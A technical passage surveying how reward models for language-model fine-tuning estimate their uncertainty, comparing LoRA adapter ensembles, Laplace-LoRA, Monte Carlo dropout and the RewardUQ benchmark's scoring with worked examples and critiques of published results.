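LoRA adapters are a compromise between copying the whole model and copying only the head. A full copy can learn its own representation of a response, but every copy takes up memory. A head needs almost no memory, but it can't recover a distinction that the shared embedding has lost. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the backbone and trains a small addition to some of its weight matrices. Each ensemble member has its own additions and usually its own head, so it computes its own embedding, but all members share one copy of the backbone in memory. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) illustrates the memory savings with a 13-billion-parameter model that takes up 25 GB, while one adapter for it takes up 30 MB.

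### How an adapter changes a layer

A layer of the backbone multiplies an input vector a by a weight matrix W. With an adapter, it computes

W a + α · B (A a).

The matrix A has r rows and compresses the input to r numbers. The matrix B has r columns and expands those numbers into a vector as long as the layer's ordinary output. The layer multiplies this vector by a fixed scaling factor α and adds it to W a, which has the same effect as replacing W with W + α · BA. Training changes only A and B. (Many implementations set the scaling factor to a constant divided by r, to limit how much the size of the update depends on the rank.)

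The rank, r, limits what the adapter can learn. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. But the adapter responds to only eight directions of the input and changes the output along only eight. Wang and colleagues added rank-8 adapters to two of the matrices in each attention layer, which gave each ensemble member about 6 million trainable weights.

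These changes happen inside the backbone, so later layers process them. An adapter can therefore restore a distinction that the final embedding has lost, such as whether a proof has a wrong sign, if earlier layers still represent it.

### Identical backbones at the start

Developers normally initialize A randomly and B to zero. BA is then zero, so every member starts with the same backbone, and members differ only in the random A, the random head and the order of the data.

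The random A matters from the first training step. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's combined weights. The gradient for B is α · G Aᵀ, and the gradient for A is α · Bᵀ G, which is zero because B is zero. A first step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes only B, and it changes the layer by

−η · α² · G AᵀA.

Full fine-tuning would change the layer by −η · G. The extra factor AᵀA affects how training on one response carries over to another. In full fine-tuning, the carry-over at this layer is proportional to u · v, the similarity between the two responses' input vectors. With an adapter, it is proportional to (Au) · (Av), their similarity after random compression. If u and v have length 1 and are unrelated, and A is scaled so that the compressed similarity equals u · v on average, the compressed similarity has a standard deviation of 1/√r,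 which is 0.35 for rank 8 and 0.125 for rank 64. The same comparison can therefore push an unrelated response's score up in one member and down in another, and more strongly when the rank is low. This is the source of the diversity, but the calculation doesn't predict how much survives training, because the random effects partly cancel over many layers and comparisons, and A starts to learn as soon as B is no longer zero.

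*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), which *RewardUQ* follows for its adapter ensemble, recommends keeping the rank low because unnecessarily high ranks can make calibration worse.

Wang and colleagues tested the sources of diversity separately on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Varying either the starting weights or the data order alone gave a useful ensemble, though data order contributed more. Their models answered through the language model's existing output layer, whereas a reward model needs a new head, and initializing that head randomly adds another source of diversity.

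Regularization can reduce this diversity. *RewardUQ* penalizes each adapter, like each MLP head, for moving away from its random starting weights. Heads with different starting weights compute different scores, so the penalty helps keep them apart. Under the standard initialization, however, every adapter starts with B at zero and leaves the backbone unchanged, so the penalty pulls the adapters towards the backbone and therefore towards one another. Only the heads would then add disagreement that doesn't depend on the data.

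### Five adapters on multiple-choice questions

The clearest early results on calibration come from question answering. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on six sets of multiple-choice questions and averaged the probabilities from five LoRA adapters. The ensemble usually had higher accuracy and a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than a single adapter. ECE is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of correct answers. They also built an ensemble by retraining only the last layer with different seeds.

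| Dataset | Training questions | Accuracy, adapters | Accuracy, last layers | ECE, adapters | ECE, last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| ARC-easy | 2,249 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| ARC-challenge | 1,119 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| MMLU social sciences | 397 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
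| MMLU STEM | 411 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The adapters are far more accurate on every dataset, which supports the argument for changing the internal representation. But they are worse calibrated on four of the six, and their calibration gets worse as the training set shrinks. After 20 passes through about 400 questions, the five adapters had probably all become overconfident, and averaging can't correct an error they share.

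Very strong weight decay on B helped because it pulls each member back towards the pretrained model. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) similarly treats the pretrained model as a Bayesian prior for its five adapters. However, Wang and colleagues found that a strong KL penalty or early stopping could remove the benefit of the ensemble by keeping the members too close to their common start, though this was less of a problem with weight decay.

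On questions from outside their training domain, the ensembles were better calibrated than single adapters, but in several of these tests no method could tell unfamiliar questions from familiar ones better than chance. The detection score was the confidence of the averaged prediction, and using the spread between adapters instead might have worked better. Reward models usually train for one or a few passes over tens of thousands of comparisons, so memorization should be less of a problem for them than for the models trained on 400 questions.

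### Adapters against heads and full copies

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the most direct early comparison for reward models in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who proposed AdvPO.) They compared three full copies of the reward model, three linear heads trained jointly with one shared backbone, and three LoRA adapters, each with its own head. The policy and the reward models all started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions but not to predict rewards.

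Adapters alone did not perform well from that starting point. So the researchers first trained the whole backbone with three heads on noisy preferences from AlpacaFarm, a collection of data and tools for studying learning from feedback. They then froze the backbone, gave each head its own adapter, and trained the adapters and heads on AlpacaFarm's human preferences. All the members inherit what the backbone learned from the noisy preferences, so their spread can't show errors from that stage unless the second stage corrects them in only some members.

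For best-of-n, Zhang, Chen and colleagues drew 50, 100 or 200 responses per prompt and repeated the experiment with ten seeds. GPT-4 compared the selected responses with a GPT-3 baseline. Responses chosen by any of the three ensembles won more often than those chosen by a single reward model, and the full copies and the adapters did best. In PPO, with five seeds, the adapters did best, followed by the heads. They couldn't run PPO with three full copies because that required loading all three at once. Ahmed and colleagues, by contrast, found three jointly trained heads about as good as three full models, but they used the ensemble's minimum score, while Zhang, Chen and colleagues used the mean.

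The PPO policies also answered the two-turn questions of MT-Bench, a benchmark that scores answers from 1 to 10:

| Ensemble | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 4.70 ± 0.12 | 3.63 ± 0.22 | 4.16 ± 0.14 |
| Linear heads | 4.73 ± 0.22 | 3.67 ± 0.19 | 4.20 ± 0.10 |
| Adapters | 4.86 ± 0.09 | 3.84 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.12 |

The first row is puzzling because, according to the paper, PPO with full copies was impossible. The row may be a single reward model under the wrong label. The adapters lead the heads by 0.15 points. If the ± values are standard errors, as in the paper's plots, the standard error of that difference is about 0.16, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

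Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tried subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, which made no significant difference for adapters or heads. Their results are therefore evidence that averaging adapters gives a better reward, but not that the adapters' disagreement contains useful information. The two-stage training may also explain part of the advantage, because it ends with human labels only. A single adapter trained in the same two stages would have been a useful control.

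### Pushing adapters apart

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, wanted to use the ensemble's disagreement as a penalty. They argue that a KL penalty gives weak protection against poor responses that the policy produces only occasionally. The KL penalty on a response is proportional to the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, so it becomes a bonus when the policy is less likely than the starting model to write the response. A penalty based on the reward model's uncertainty could discourage these responses, but the team found that ordinary LoRA ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, and attributed this to a lack of diversity among the adapters.

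Their remedy is to reward differences between the adapters' A matrices during training. They stack the A matrices of all N members into one matrix with N · r rows. This matrix has rank r if the members are identical and rank N · r if all its rows are independent. Rank is hard to optimize directly, so they maximize the ratio of the matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). Dividing by the Frobenius norm stops training from raising the measure simply by enlarging the weights.

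For two rank-1 members whose rows have length 1, the ratio is 1 if the rows point in the same direction, 1.37 if they are 60 degrees apart and 1.41 if they are perpendicular.

The ablation gives little support to the added term. Zhai and colleagues trained ensembles of five adapters on an OPT model of about 350 million parameters for TL;DR summaries and on Llama 2 7B for helpful dialogue:

| Base model | Training method | Accuracy | ECE |
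|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | One fully fine-tuned model | 0.694 | 0.485 |
| OPT | Adapter ensemble | 0.697 | 0.480 |
| OPT | Adapter ensemble with diversity term | 0.697 | 0.481 |
| Llama 2 7B | One fully fine-tuned model | 0.685 | 0.515 |
| Llama 2 7B | Adapter ensemble | 0.710 | 0.496 |
| Llama 2 7B | Adapter ensemble with diversity term | 0.720 | 0.485 |

The term changed almost nothing on OPT and raised accuracy by one percentage point on Llama 2, with no error bars. The ECE values are also strangely high. A model that gave every pair a 50% chance and was right 70% of the time would have an ECE of only 0.2. Zhai and colleagues rescaled the margins so that the largest one corresponded to 99% confidence, and the values may reflect that choice more than the quality of the models. ECE also measures the ensemble's averaged prediction, not the spread among its members.

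The better evidence comes from tracking the spread during reinforcement learning. With the ordinary ensemble, the spread rose quickly until the policy reached a KL divergence of about 50, which made it hard to separate good responses from those of overoptimized policies at divergences of 50 to 100. With the diversity term, the spread rose gradually throughout.

Optimizing the mean of the diverse ensemble still led to clear overoptimization. Zhai and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty proportional to the difference between a response's spread and the average spread of all responses seen so far. With this penalty, overoptimization disappeared in the summarization experiment, which had four seeds. On both tasks, the final policies also received higher gold scores than policies trained against one fully fine-tuned reward model. But the researchers never combined the penalty with an ordinary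 adapter ensemble, so the diversity term may not have contributed to these results. They also warn that the method can penalize good responses too heavily, and that computing the nuclear norm takes extra time.

### Whether the added differences fall on errors

More disagreement is useful only if it appears where the reward model is wrong. Suppose an ensemble's natural spread has a correlation of 0.36 with its error, the best figure that Gleave and Irving found. Suppose also that a diversity term adds disagreement unrelated to the error. If the added part varies as much between responses as the natural part, the correlation falls to 0.36/√2, or about 0.25. If the added part is the same for every response, it doesn't change their ranking, and subtracting the average spread removes it.

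The nuclear-norm term depends only on the weights, so nothing in it directs disagreement towards errors. It may not even change the scores, because doubling a member's A and halving its B changes the ratio but leaves the scores the same. The ratio is also close to its maximum from the start. For five adapters of rank 8 on a layer with 4,096 inputs, the 40 random rows are nearly perpendicular, and the ratio begins at about 99.9% of its maximum. The term can still stop the adapters from later concentrating on the same few input directions, which helps if those directions reflect a shared mistake but does harm if they distinguish good responses from bad ones.

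Zhai and colleagues also apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the average of the members' scores, not to each member separately. Three members with margins of 2, 2 and 2 have a loss of 0.13, and so do three with margins of 6, 2 and −2, because both averages are 2. If the loss were applied to each member separately, the second group's average loss would be 0.75, and training would push the third member's margin toward a positive value. The averaged loss doesn't penalize members for disagreeing about comparisons in the training data, so their spread need not shrink where data are plentiful.

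Random prior functions handle this better because the data override the initial differences wherever there are enough comparisons. A developer could also train each member separately on the labeled comparisons and reward disagreement only on unlabeled responses from the policy.

*Soft Specialists* (2026) trains LoRA adapters jointly on preference data and gives each comparison more weight in the adapters that already fit it well, so the data determine where the adapters differ. A setting α controls how far they specialize. The paper suggests using the resulting disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, but this could be misleading. If half the raters like short answers and half like long ones, one adapter may learn each preference. The two would then keep disagreeing about length however many comparisons were added, even though each was right about its own group of raters.

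Other recent work puts the adapters on the policy instead of the reward model. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) measures disagreement among adapters of a code-writing model at each token, after subtracting each adapter's own uncertainty. Most tokens in a program are indentation, brackets and keywords, on which the adapters trivially agree. A reward model that gives one score per response can't show which part caused the disagreement.

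There is less evidence on adapters in reward models than citations suggest. *RewardUQ* lists *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) among the adapter ensembles, but the five GPT-2 reward models in that paper were trained without adapters. Each was trained on about 145,000 comparisons, a random 90% of the full training set, so they belong with the full copies trained on different samples. In *RewardUQ*'s own experiments, adapters did better than heads on a frozen backbone when both started from a general language model, but no design was best in every case.

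### One adapter and a Gaussian around it

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, train one adapter and calculate how uncertain its weights are. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, extends the Bayesian linear head to the inside of the backbone. After ordinary training, the developer computes the gradient J of a response's score with respect to every adapter weight, which shows how much the score would move if each weight changed slightly. The variance of the score is then

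J Σ Jᵀ, where Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹.

F is the curvature of the loss, and λ is the strength of a Gaussian prior centred on zero. For a linear head, the gradient of the score w · z with respect to w is the embedding z, so the formula becomes the one for the Bayesian linear head.

An adapter with 6 million weights would need a curvature matrix with 36 trillion entries. As *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes, Laplace-LoRA therefore uses an approximation called KFAC, which builds the curvature from products of much smaller matrices. The method also treats the score as a linear function of the adapter weights near the trained solution. Its single Gaussian around one solution can't represent the quite different solutions that separately trained adapters can reach. But its variance doesn't depend on which few seeds the developer ran, and it stays large along directions that the comparisons leave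 undetermined, where the adapters in an ensemble might give similar scores by chance.

Yang and colleagues tested the method in the same kind of gold-model experiment as Coste and colleagues. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion and the reward model only 70 million. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 12,500 responses and selected the best of n by score, minus a penalty proportional to either the standard deviation or the variance. Without a penalty, the gold score eventually fell as n grew. Both penalties improved the gold score considerably, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better when n was small. The penalties also lowered the selected responses' scores more as n grew, as expected if uncertainty grows with optimization.

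Averaging the scores of separately trained adapters also worked much better than using a single reward model, and adding the Laplace penalty helped further. When combining the two, Yang and colleagues assume that the members' errors are independent, so their formula understates the uncertainty of the mean if the errors are positively correlated. The formula also ignores how far apart the members' scores are, so two responses with the same mean score and the same Laplace variances get the same penalty, even if the members agree about one and disagree strongly about the other.

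The paper's conclusion claims that the benefit extends to reinforcement learning, but the paper reports no reinforcement learning results with the penalty. A 70-million-parameter reward model is also too small to show how well the approximation works for current reward models. The later *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites Laplace-LoRA as a motivation, but its reward model instead infers a distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations in the prompt.

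*LoRA-Ensemble* compared an ensemble of LoRA adapters with the Laplace method on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The ensemble was more accurate and gave better probabilities by two of three measures, while the Laplace method had a marginally lower ECE. The test text resembled the training data, so the extra uncertainty that the Laplace method assigns to unfamiliar directions had little chance to help.

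## Monte Carlo dropout as an implicit ensemble

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout gets a spread of scores by sampling from a single trained model, whereas the Laplace method calculates a spread from one trained adapter. Dropout was introduced to prevent overfitting. At each training step, it sets a random subset of a layer's units to zero so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one. Developers normally switch it off after training. If they leave it on, the same response gets a slightly different score on every pass, and they can treat each random pattern of zeros, or *mask*, as a member of an ensemble.

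Dropout is attractive because one trained model can supply as many ensemble members as the developer wants to sample. A layer of 4,096 units has 2^4,096 possible dropout masks, and going from 5 members to 100 requires no more training. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) considered separate copies, LoRA adapters and epistemic networks (extra layers that take a random input), but chose dropout because it used less memory. In their initial studies, dropout worked about as well as epistemic networks.

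### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

All the masks act on the same trained weights, so it isn't obvious why differences between their predictions should reflect a lack of knowledge. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani offered a reason in 2016. A Bayesian keeps a distribution, called the *posterior*, over all the sets of weights that the data leave plausible. The spread of predictions across the posterior is the epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network, so *variational inference* looks for the closest match within a simpler family of distributions. In Gal and Ghahramani's family, the weights leaving each unit either have their trained values or are all zero.

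Finding the closest match means maximizing

expected log-likelihood of the data − KL divergence from the prior.

Estimating the first term with one random mask per training example gives ordinary dropout training. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero and the dropout rate is fixed, the second term is approximately an L2 penalty on the weights. A developer who trains with dropout and weight decay has therefore already fitted the approximate posterior, and each mask used at scoring time gives a sample from it. The samples are more useful the more closely this restricted family can match the real posterior.

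### What dropout before a linear head measures

The simplest place for dropout in a reward model is just before the head. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) used a version of this, with dropout on the last layer of a network trained on preferences between recorded behaviours.

Let w be the weights of a linear head and z the embedding. With dropout rate p, each coordinate zᵢ becomes 0 with probability p and zᵢ/(1 − p) otherwise. The rescaling keeps its average at zᵢ, so the average score across masks is the ordinary score w · z. The variance of one coordinate's contribution is

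(1 − p) · (wᵢzᵢ/(1 − p))² − (wᵢzᵢ)² = p/(1 − p) · wᵢ²zᵢ².

The masks drop coordinates independently, so the variances add up:

variance of the score = p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²zᵢ².

With dropout rate p = 0.1, weights w = (1, −1) and features z = (2, 2), the two coordinates contribute 2 and −2, so the score is 0. Under dropout, its variance is 8/9 ≈ 0.89 and its standard deviation is 0.94. Dropping only the first coordinate gives a score of −2.22, and dropping only the second gives 2.22, each with 9% probability. With w = (1, 1), the score would be 4, but the standard deviation would still be 0.94. If 4,096 equal contributions added up to the same score of 4, the standard deviation would be only 0.02. The spread measures how much a score depends on individual coordinates, which is only indirectly related to missing knowledge.

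The formula also shows that dropout can miss uncertainty caused by gaps in the training data. If the training comparisons contain no information about a coordinate, weight decay pulls its weight to zero. Dropping that coordinate then changes nothing, even though the Bayesian linear head is most uncertain in that direction.

Dropout can also understate uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data. The standard deviation is a weighted length of the embedding, so its value halfway between two embeddings can't exceed the larger of its values at those embeddings. The Bayesian linear head has the same limitation. *Pathologies of Factorised Gaussian and MC Dropout Posteriors in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves a related result for networks with one hidden layer. In some simple situations, MC dropout cannot both fit the data confidently and become more uncertain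 between well-separated clusters. A reward model trained on one-line answers and long essays might need to do both when it scores answers of medium length.

When computing a margin, the developer should apply the same dropout mask to both responses. For the earlier pair with embeddings (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5), with w = (1, 1) and p = 0.1, the standard deviation of the margin is 0.33 with a shared mask and 4.72 with separate masks, because under separate masks the large first coordinate no longer cancels.

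### More data, same spread

The variance formula does not include the number of training examples. Ian Osband made this objection in a 2016 note on risk, uncertainty and the dangers of dropout, and *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, of which he is the first author, states it as a lemma. For any network, loss and regularizer, training with a fixed dropout rate gives the same distribution of predictions even if every example is repeated many times. The paper calls the lemma "somewhat contrived", since real data are not exact duplicates, but it shows that the spread of predictions need not narrow as the dataset grows.

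In the example where A won seven of ten comparisons with B, suppose that the two embeddings differ in a single coordinate and that the dropout rate p is 0.1. When a mask drops that coordinate, the margin is 0 whatever the coordinate's weight, so training adjusts the weight only through the other masks, bringing the margin under those masks to ln(7/3) = 0.85. The margin is then 0.85 under 90% of masks and 0 under the rest, so its standard deviation is 0.25.

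| Comparisons | Wins for A | Spread from bootstrapping | Spread from dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.63 | 0 |

The dropout spread is too small for ten comparisons and too large for a thousand. In the last row, the spread is zero because the fitted margin is zero, even though ten comparisons are far too few to show that raters are evenly split.

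The usual reply is that the developer can tune the dropout rate. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, proves for linear regression that the best rate under the variational objective tends to zero as data accumulate, so the spread disappears, as it should. In the chapter's experiments, networks with three hidden layers learned a rate for each layer from artificial data. The first layer's rate was close to zero at every data size, while the other layers' rates fell from near 0.5 with 10 data points to between 0.1 and 0.2 with 10,000.

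That moves in the right direction, but not very far. By the one-layer formula, cutting the rate from 0.5 to 0.15 divides the spread by about 2.4, while a thousand times as much data should divide the sampling error by about 32. (The comparison is rough, since these networks had dropout in several layers.)

Finding a good dropout rate is also difficult, because a grid search means retraining the model for each candidate, which is prohibitive for large models. *Concrete Dropout* avoids this by replacing the on-off masks with continuous ones, so that gradient descent can learn the rate along with the weights. But in one of three noise settings that *Deep Insights* tested, the objective favoured a rate of 0.5 over no dropout, although the network without dropout predicted the test data better. *Randomized Prior Functions* adds that learning the rate doesn't guarantee how fast the approximation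 improves or how close it is to exact inference.

Both the objection and the reply are mostly about the overall size of the spread. With the weights fixed, changing the dropout rate p before a linear head multiplies every response's spread by the same factor, so the ranking of responses by spread stays the same. Changing the rate therefore can't make the spread small on familiar prompts while keeping it large on unfamiliar ones. The choice of rate matters little to a developer who only needs a ranking or who sets the strength of a penalty by validation.

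### The policy as its own reward model

With language models, the best-known version of MC dropout has no reward head at all. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. If a policy maximizes a reward r minus γ times the KL divergence from a reference model, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/γ) / Z(x),

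where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = γ · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + γ · log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the margin. DPO puts the remaining difference of log-ratios into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly. The trained policy contains an implicit reward model. With γ = 0.1, the value Mehta and colleagues used, a response that is 100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference has a reward of 0.46, ignoring the Z term.

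Dropout is applied just before the output layer, which turns the embedding at each position into a probability for every possible next token. Each mask changes those probabilities and therefore the reward. *RewardUQ* samples K masks, calculates the reward under each, and takes the mean and standard deviation. Under every mask, the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so leaving out the Z term sets the reward's zero point by the same rule for every ensemble member, and no centring penalty is needed.

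Its spread is harder to interpret than that of a reward head. For small disturbances, the variance of a token's log-probability is approximately

p/(1 − p) · Σ zᵢ² · (wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)²,

where w holds the output weights of that token and w̄ is the average of all tokens' weights, each counted in proportion to its probability. If the token has probability q, the difference w − w̄ is (1 − q) times the gap between its weights and the average of the alternatives. The factor is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99% and 0.9 for one with 10%. Most of the spread therefore comes from places where the model did not expect the chosen word. Often several words would have been equally good there, and no further comparisons would reduce that uncertainty.

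The spread is nonzero even before preference training starts. The policy then equals the reference, so every response has an implicit reward of exactly 0 with dropout off. But the masks apply only to the policy, so its log-ratios vary from mask to mask. This variation comes entirely from the language model's predictions of text. It could serve as a rough prior, but it contains no information from the preference comparisons, and a short DPO run with a low learning rate may not change it much.

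### Rewards that add up over tokens

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so longer responses tend to have larger spreads, by an amount that depends on the calculation. Mehta and colleagues compute a standard deviation for each token and add these up, which amounts to assuming that a mask that raises the log-probability of one token raises it for all of them. As printed, their formula squares the log-probabilities without subtracting the mean, which would measure how improbable a token is, but they call the result a standard deviation, so this is probably a misprint. *RewardUQ* adds up the log-probabilities under each mask first and then takes the standard deviation of the totals, so changes in opposite directions can cancel.

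Suppose every token's log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 across masks:

| Tokens in the response | Sum of the tokens' SDs | SD of the sum, tokens correlated at 0.1 | SD of the sum, tokens independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 400 | 40 | 12.8 | 2 |

Going from 100 tokens to 400 quadruples the first measure and doubles the last. A penalty on this spread would favour short answers, and a rule that selects uncertain responses would favour long ones, whether or not the reward model is less reliable on long answers. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects the first measure but overcorrects the last. Mehta and colleagues did not test how length affects the spread, so the effect of length on their results is unknown. A simple test would be to check whether the spread still predicts errors among responses of equal length.

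### Choosing and weighting comparisons with dropout

Mehta and colleagues used the spread to choose which prompts to label. From each batch of 96 prompts, they sampled several responses per prompt and computed optimistic and pessimistic bounds on the chance that each response would beat one from the starting model. The bounds were four standard deviations either side of the mean log-probability. They kept the 32 prompts with the largest gap between the best optimistic bound and the best pessimistic bound. For each of these, they paired the response with the highest optimistic bound with another chosen at random, and GPT-4o mini labeled the pair in place of people.

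Mehta and colleagues added a dropout layer with a rate of 0.05 near the end of each model and kept it active during the supervised fine-tuning that precedes DPO. They used GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3 8B, with data covering helpful and harmless dialogue, Reddit answers, haikus and questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. GPT-4o compared the trained policies with the starting models. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the method generally beat random selection later in training, and they report a gain of over 13% relative to the baselines. They also call the results somewhat noisy, with high standard errors and few seeds.

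These experiments can't show how much dropout contributed, because the method differs from random selection in how it chooses both prompts and responses, and no run used the same rule with another source of uncertainty. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and existing comparisons, choosing prompts just by the variance of the log-probabilities did worse than a rule based on the gap between optimistic and pessimistic rewards. Both rules used dropout, which suggests that how a developer uses the spread matters as well as its source.

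They also measured the variance across dropout masks on 20,560 *Jeopardy!* clues, which the model could answer or leave blank. Incorrect answers had the highest variance. Correct answers had lower variance when the model chose to answer and high variance when it preferred a blank. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the estimates are "somewhat meaningful", but the pattern may only reflect token probability. Incorrect answers are presumably less probable under a model that knows the subject, and under the token formula, improbable tokens have a higher variance almost by construction. A better test would check whether the variance adds information beyond the probability. The study also used the model before preference training, so the result concerns its knowledge of trivia, not of what people prefer.

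Other work applies the spread to comparisons that already have labels. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on weighted preference data because some labels are wrong and some comparisons matter more than others. It sets the initial weights from a combination of model uncertainty and prediction disagreement, then refines them iteratively. *RewardUQ* lists the method among those based on MC dropout. High uncertainty is ambiguous here because it can mark a mislabeled pair that deserves less weight or an unfamiliar one that deserves more. Since refinement may correct poor initial weights, a better final reward model is not in itself evidence that the dropout spread helped. Testing that would require a second run with the same refinement but equal initial weights.

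## Which design's spread best predicts the reward model's errors

Few studies of reward-model ensembles compare more than one design, and those that do usually judge the designs by the policies they help to train. *RewardUQ*, released by a group at ETH Zurich in February 2026, compares the spreads themselves. It covers 20 MLP heads, eight LoRA adapters of rank 16, 20 dropout masks on a policy trained with DPO, and the Bayesian linear head, whose spread is calculated from a formula. Which design looks best depends heavily on how the spreads are scored.

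### From a spread to a range of probabilities

*RewardUQ* takes each response's score r and spread u and forms an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β controls the width. For two responses A and B, the intervals give bounds on the probability that a rater prefers A:

lower bound = σ((r_A − βu_A) − (r_B + βu_B))

upper bound = σ((r_A + βu_A) − (r_B − βu_B)).

Suppose A scores 2.0 with a spread of 0.3, B scores 0.5 with a spread of 0.2, and β is 2. A's interval runs from 1.4 to 2.6 and B's from 0.1 to 0.9. The margin of 1.5 gives A an 82% chance of winning, with bounds of 62% and 92%. *RewardUQ* counts this prediction as *confident* because the intervals don't overlap, which means the range of probabilities excludes 50%. If B's spread were 0.6, its interval would reach 1.7, the lower bound would fall to 43%, and the prediction would be *unconfident*.

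A prediction is also true if the label favours the higher-scoring response, and false otherwise. With a useful spread, most true predictions are confident and most false ones are unconfident.

### What calibration leaves out

*RewardUQ* also measures calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). The paper groups similar predictions and averages the gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed share of wins across groups. It counts every comparison in both orders, so a 70% prediction for A is also a 30% prediction for B.

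The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) applies the same idea to the bounds, but counts only violations. If the upper bounds in a group average 60%, the gap is 6 points when the responses win 66% of the time and zero when they win 55% of the time.

A low ECE or EBCE doesn't mean that the spread is informative. When each pair appears in both orders, a model that predicts 50% for every pair has an ECE of zero, because the first response wins in exactly half of the entries. A model with extremely wide bounds has an EBCE of zero. With no spread, both bounds equal the prediction, and the EBCE is half the ECE, because each group whose prediction is too low has a mirror image whose prediction is too high. A model with an ECE of 0.02 and no spread would therefore have an EBCE of 0.01, which is the limit that *RewardUQ* used when choosing settings.

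### One score for accuracy and confidence

To rank the designs, *RewardUQ* combines the counts into a single score. Let T and F be the numbers of true and false predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of those that are confident. The score is

CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT),

with α = 0.2 in the main comparison. Take 100 pairs with 40 confident true, 30 unconfident true, 5 confident false and 25 unconfident false predictions. The score is 40/76 − 5/44 = 0.41. If the same model had no spread, all its predictions would be confident, and the score would be 70/76 − 30/44 = 0.24.

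The next table adds some invented variations on this model and shows how the choice of α affects them:

| Model | Confident true | Confident false | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.2 | Score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% accurate, as above | 40 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Same model, smaller β | 60 | 15 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Same model, larger β | 15 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Same model, no spread | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
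| Same model, confident on a random half | 35 | 15 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 85% accurate, no spread | 85 | 15 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With α = 0, the score depends only on how confidence differs between true and false predictions. With α = 1, a model can do better by having no spread, as the first and fourth rows show. The compromise, α = 0.2, rewards both an informative spread and accuracy. In the last row, a more accurate model with no spread beats every version of the less accurate one. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the spread is good. The score also changes with β, even though β doesn't affect which responses look most uncertain.

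### Four designs on two kinds of backbone

*RewardUQ* started some of its models from Qwen3 general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It started the others from the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are finished reward models built on Qwen3 and have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The researchers trained each design for one pass over UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons labelled by a language model. Using about 1,000 further UltraFeedback comparisons, they chose the settings with the best ranking score among those with an ECE of at most 0.05 and an EBCE of at most 0.01. They also trained each design on a Skywork dataset of about 77,000 comparisons and on the 273,000 used for the Tulu 3 8B model. They ran the final test on RewardBench and averaged the results over its four categories.

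No design won throughout. The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it trailed the MLP heads when UltraFeedback was the training set. *RewardUQ* therefore doesn't recommend one design for every case. (It shows the scores in charts without listing them, so the size of the Bayesian head's lead is hard to state.)

The UltraFeedback result may partly reflect tuning. The search used UltraFeedback data and tried 27 combinations of settings for the MLP heads but nine for the Bayesian head, so it was more likely to find settings for the MLP heads that suit that dataset.

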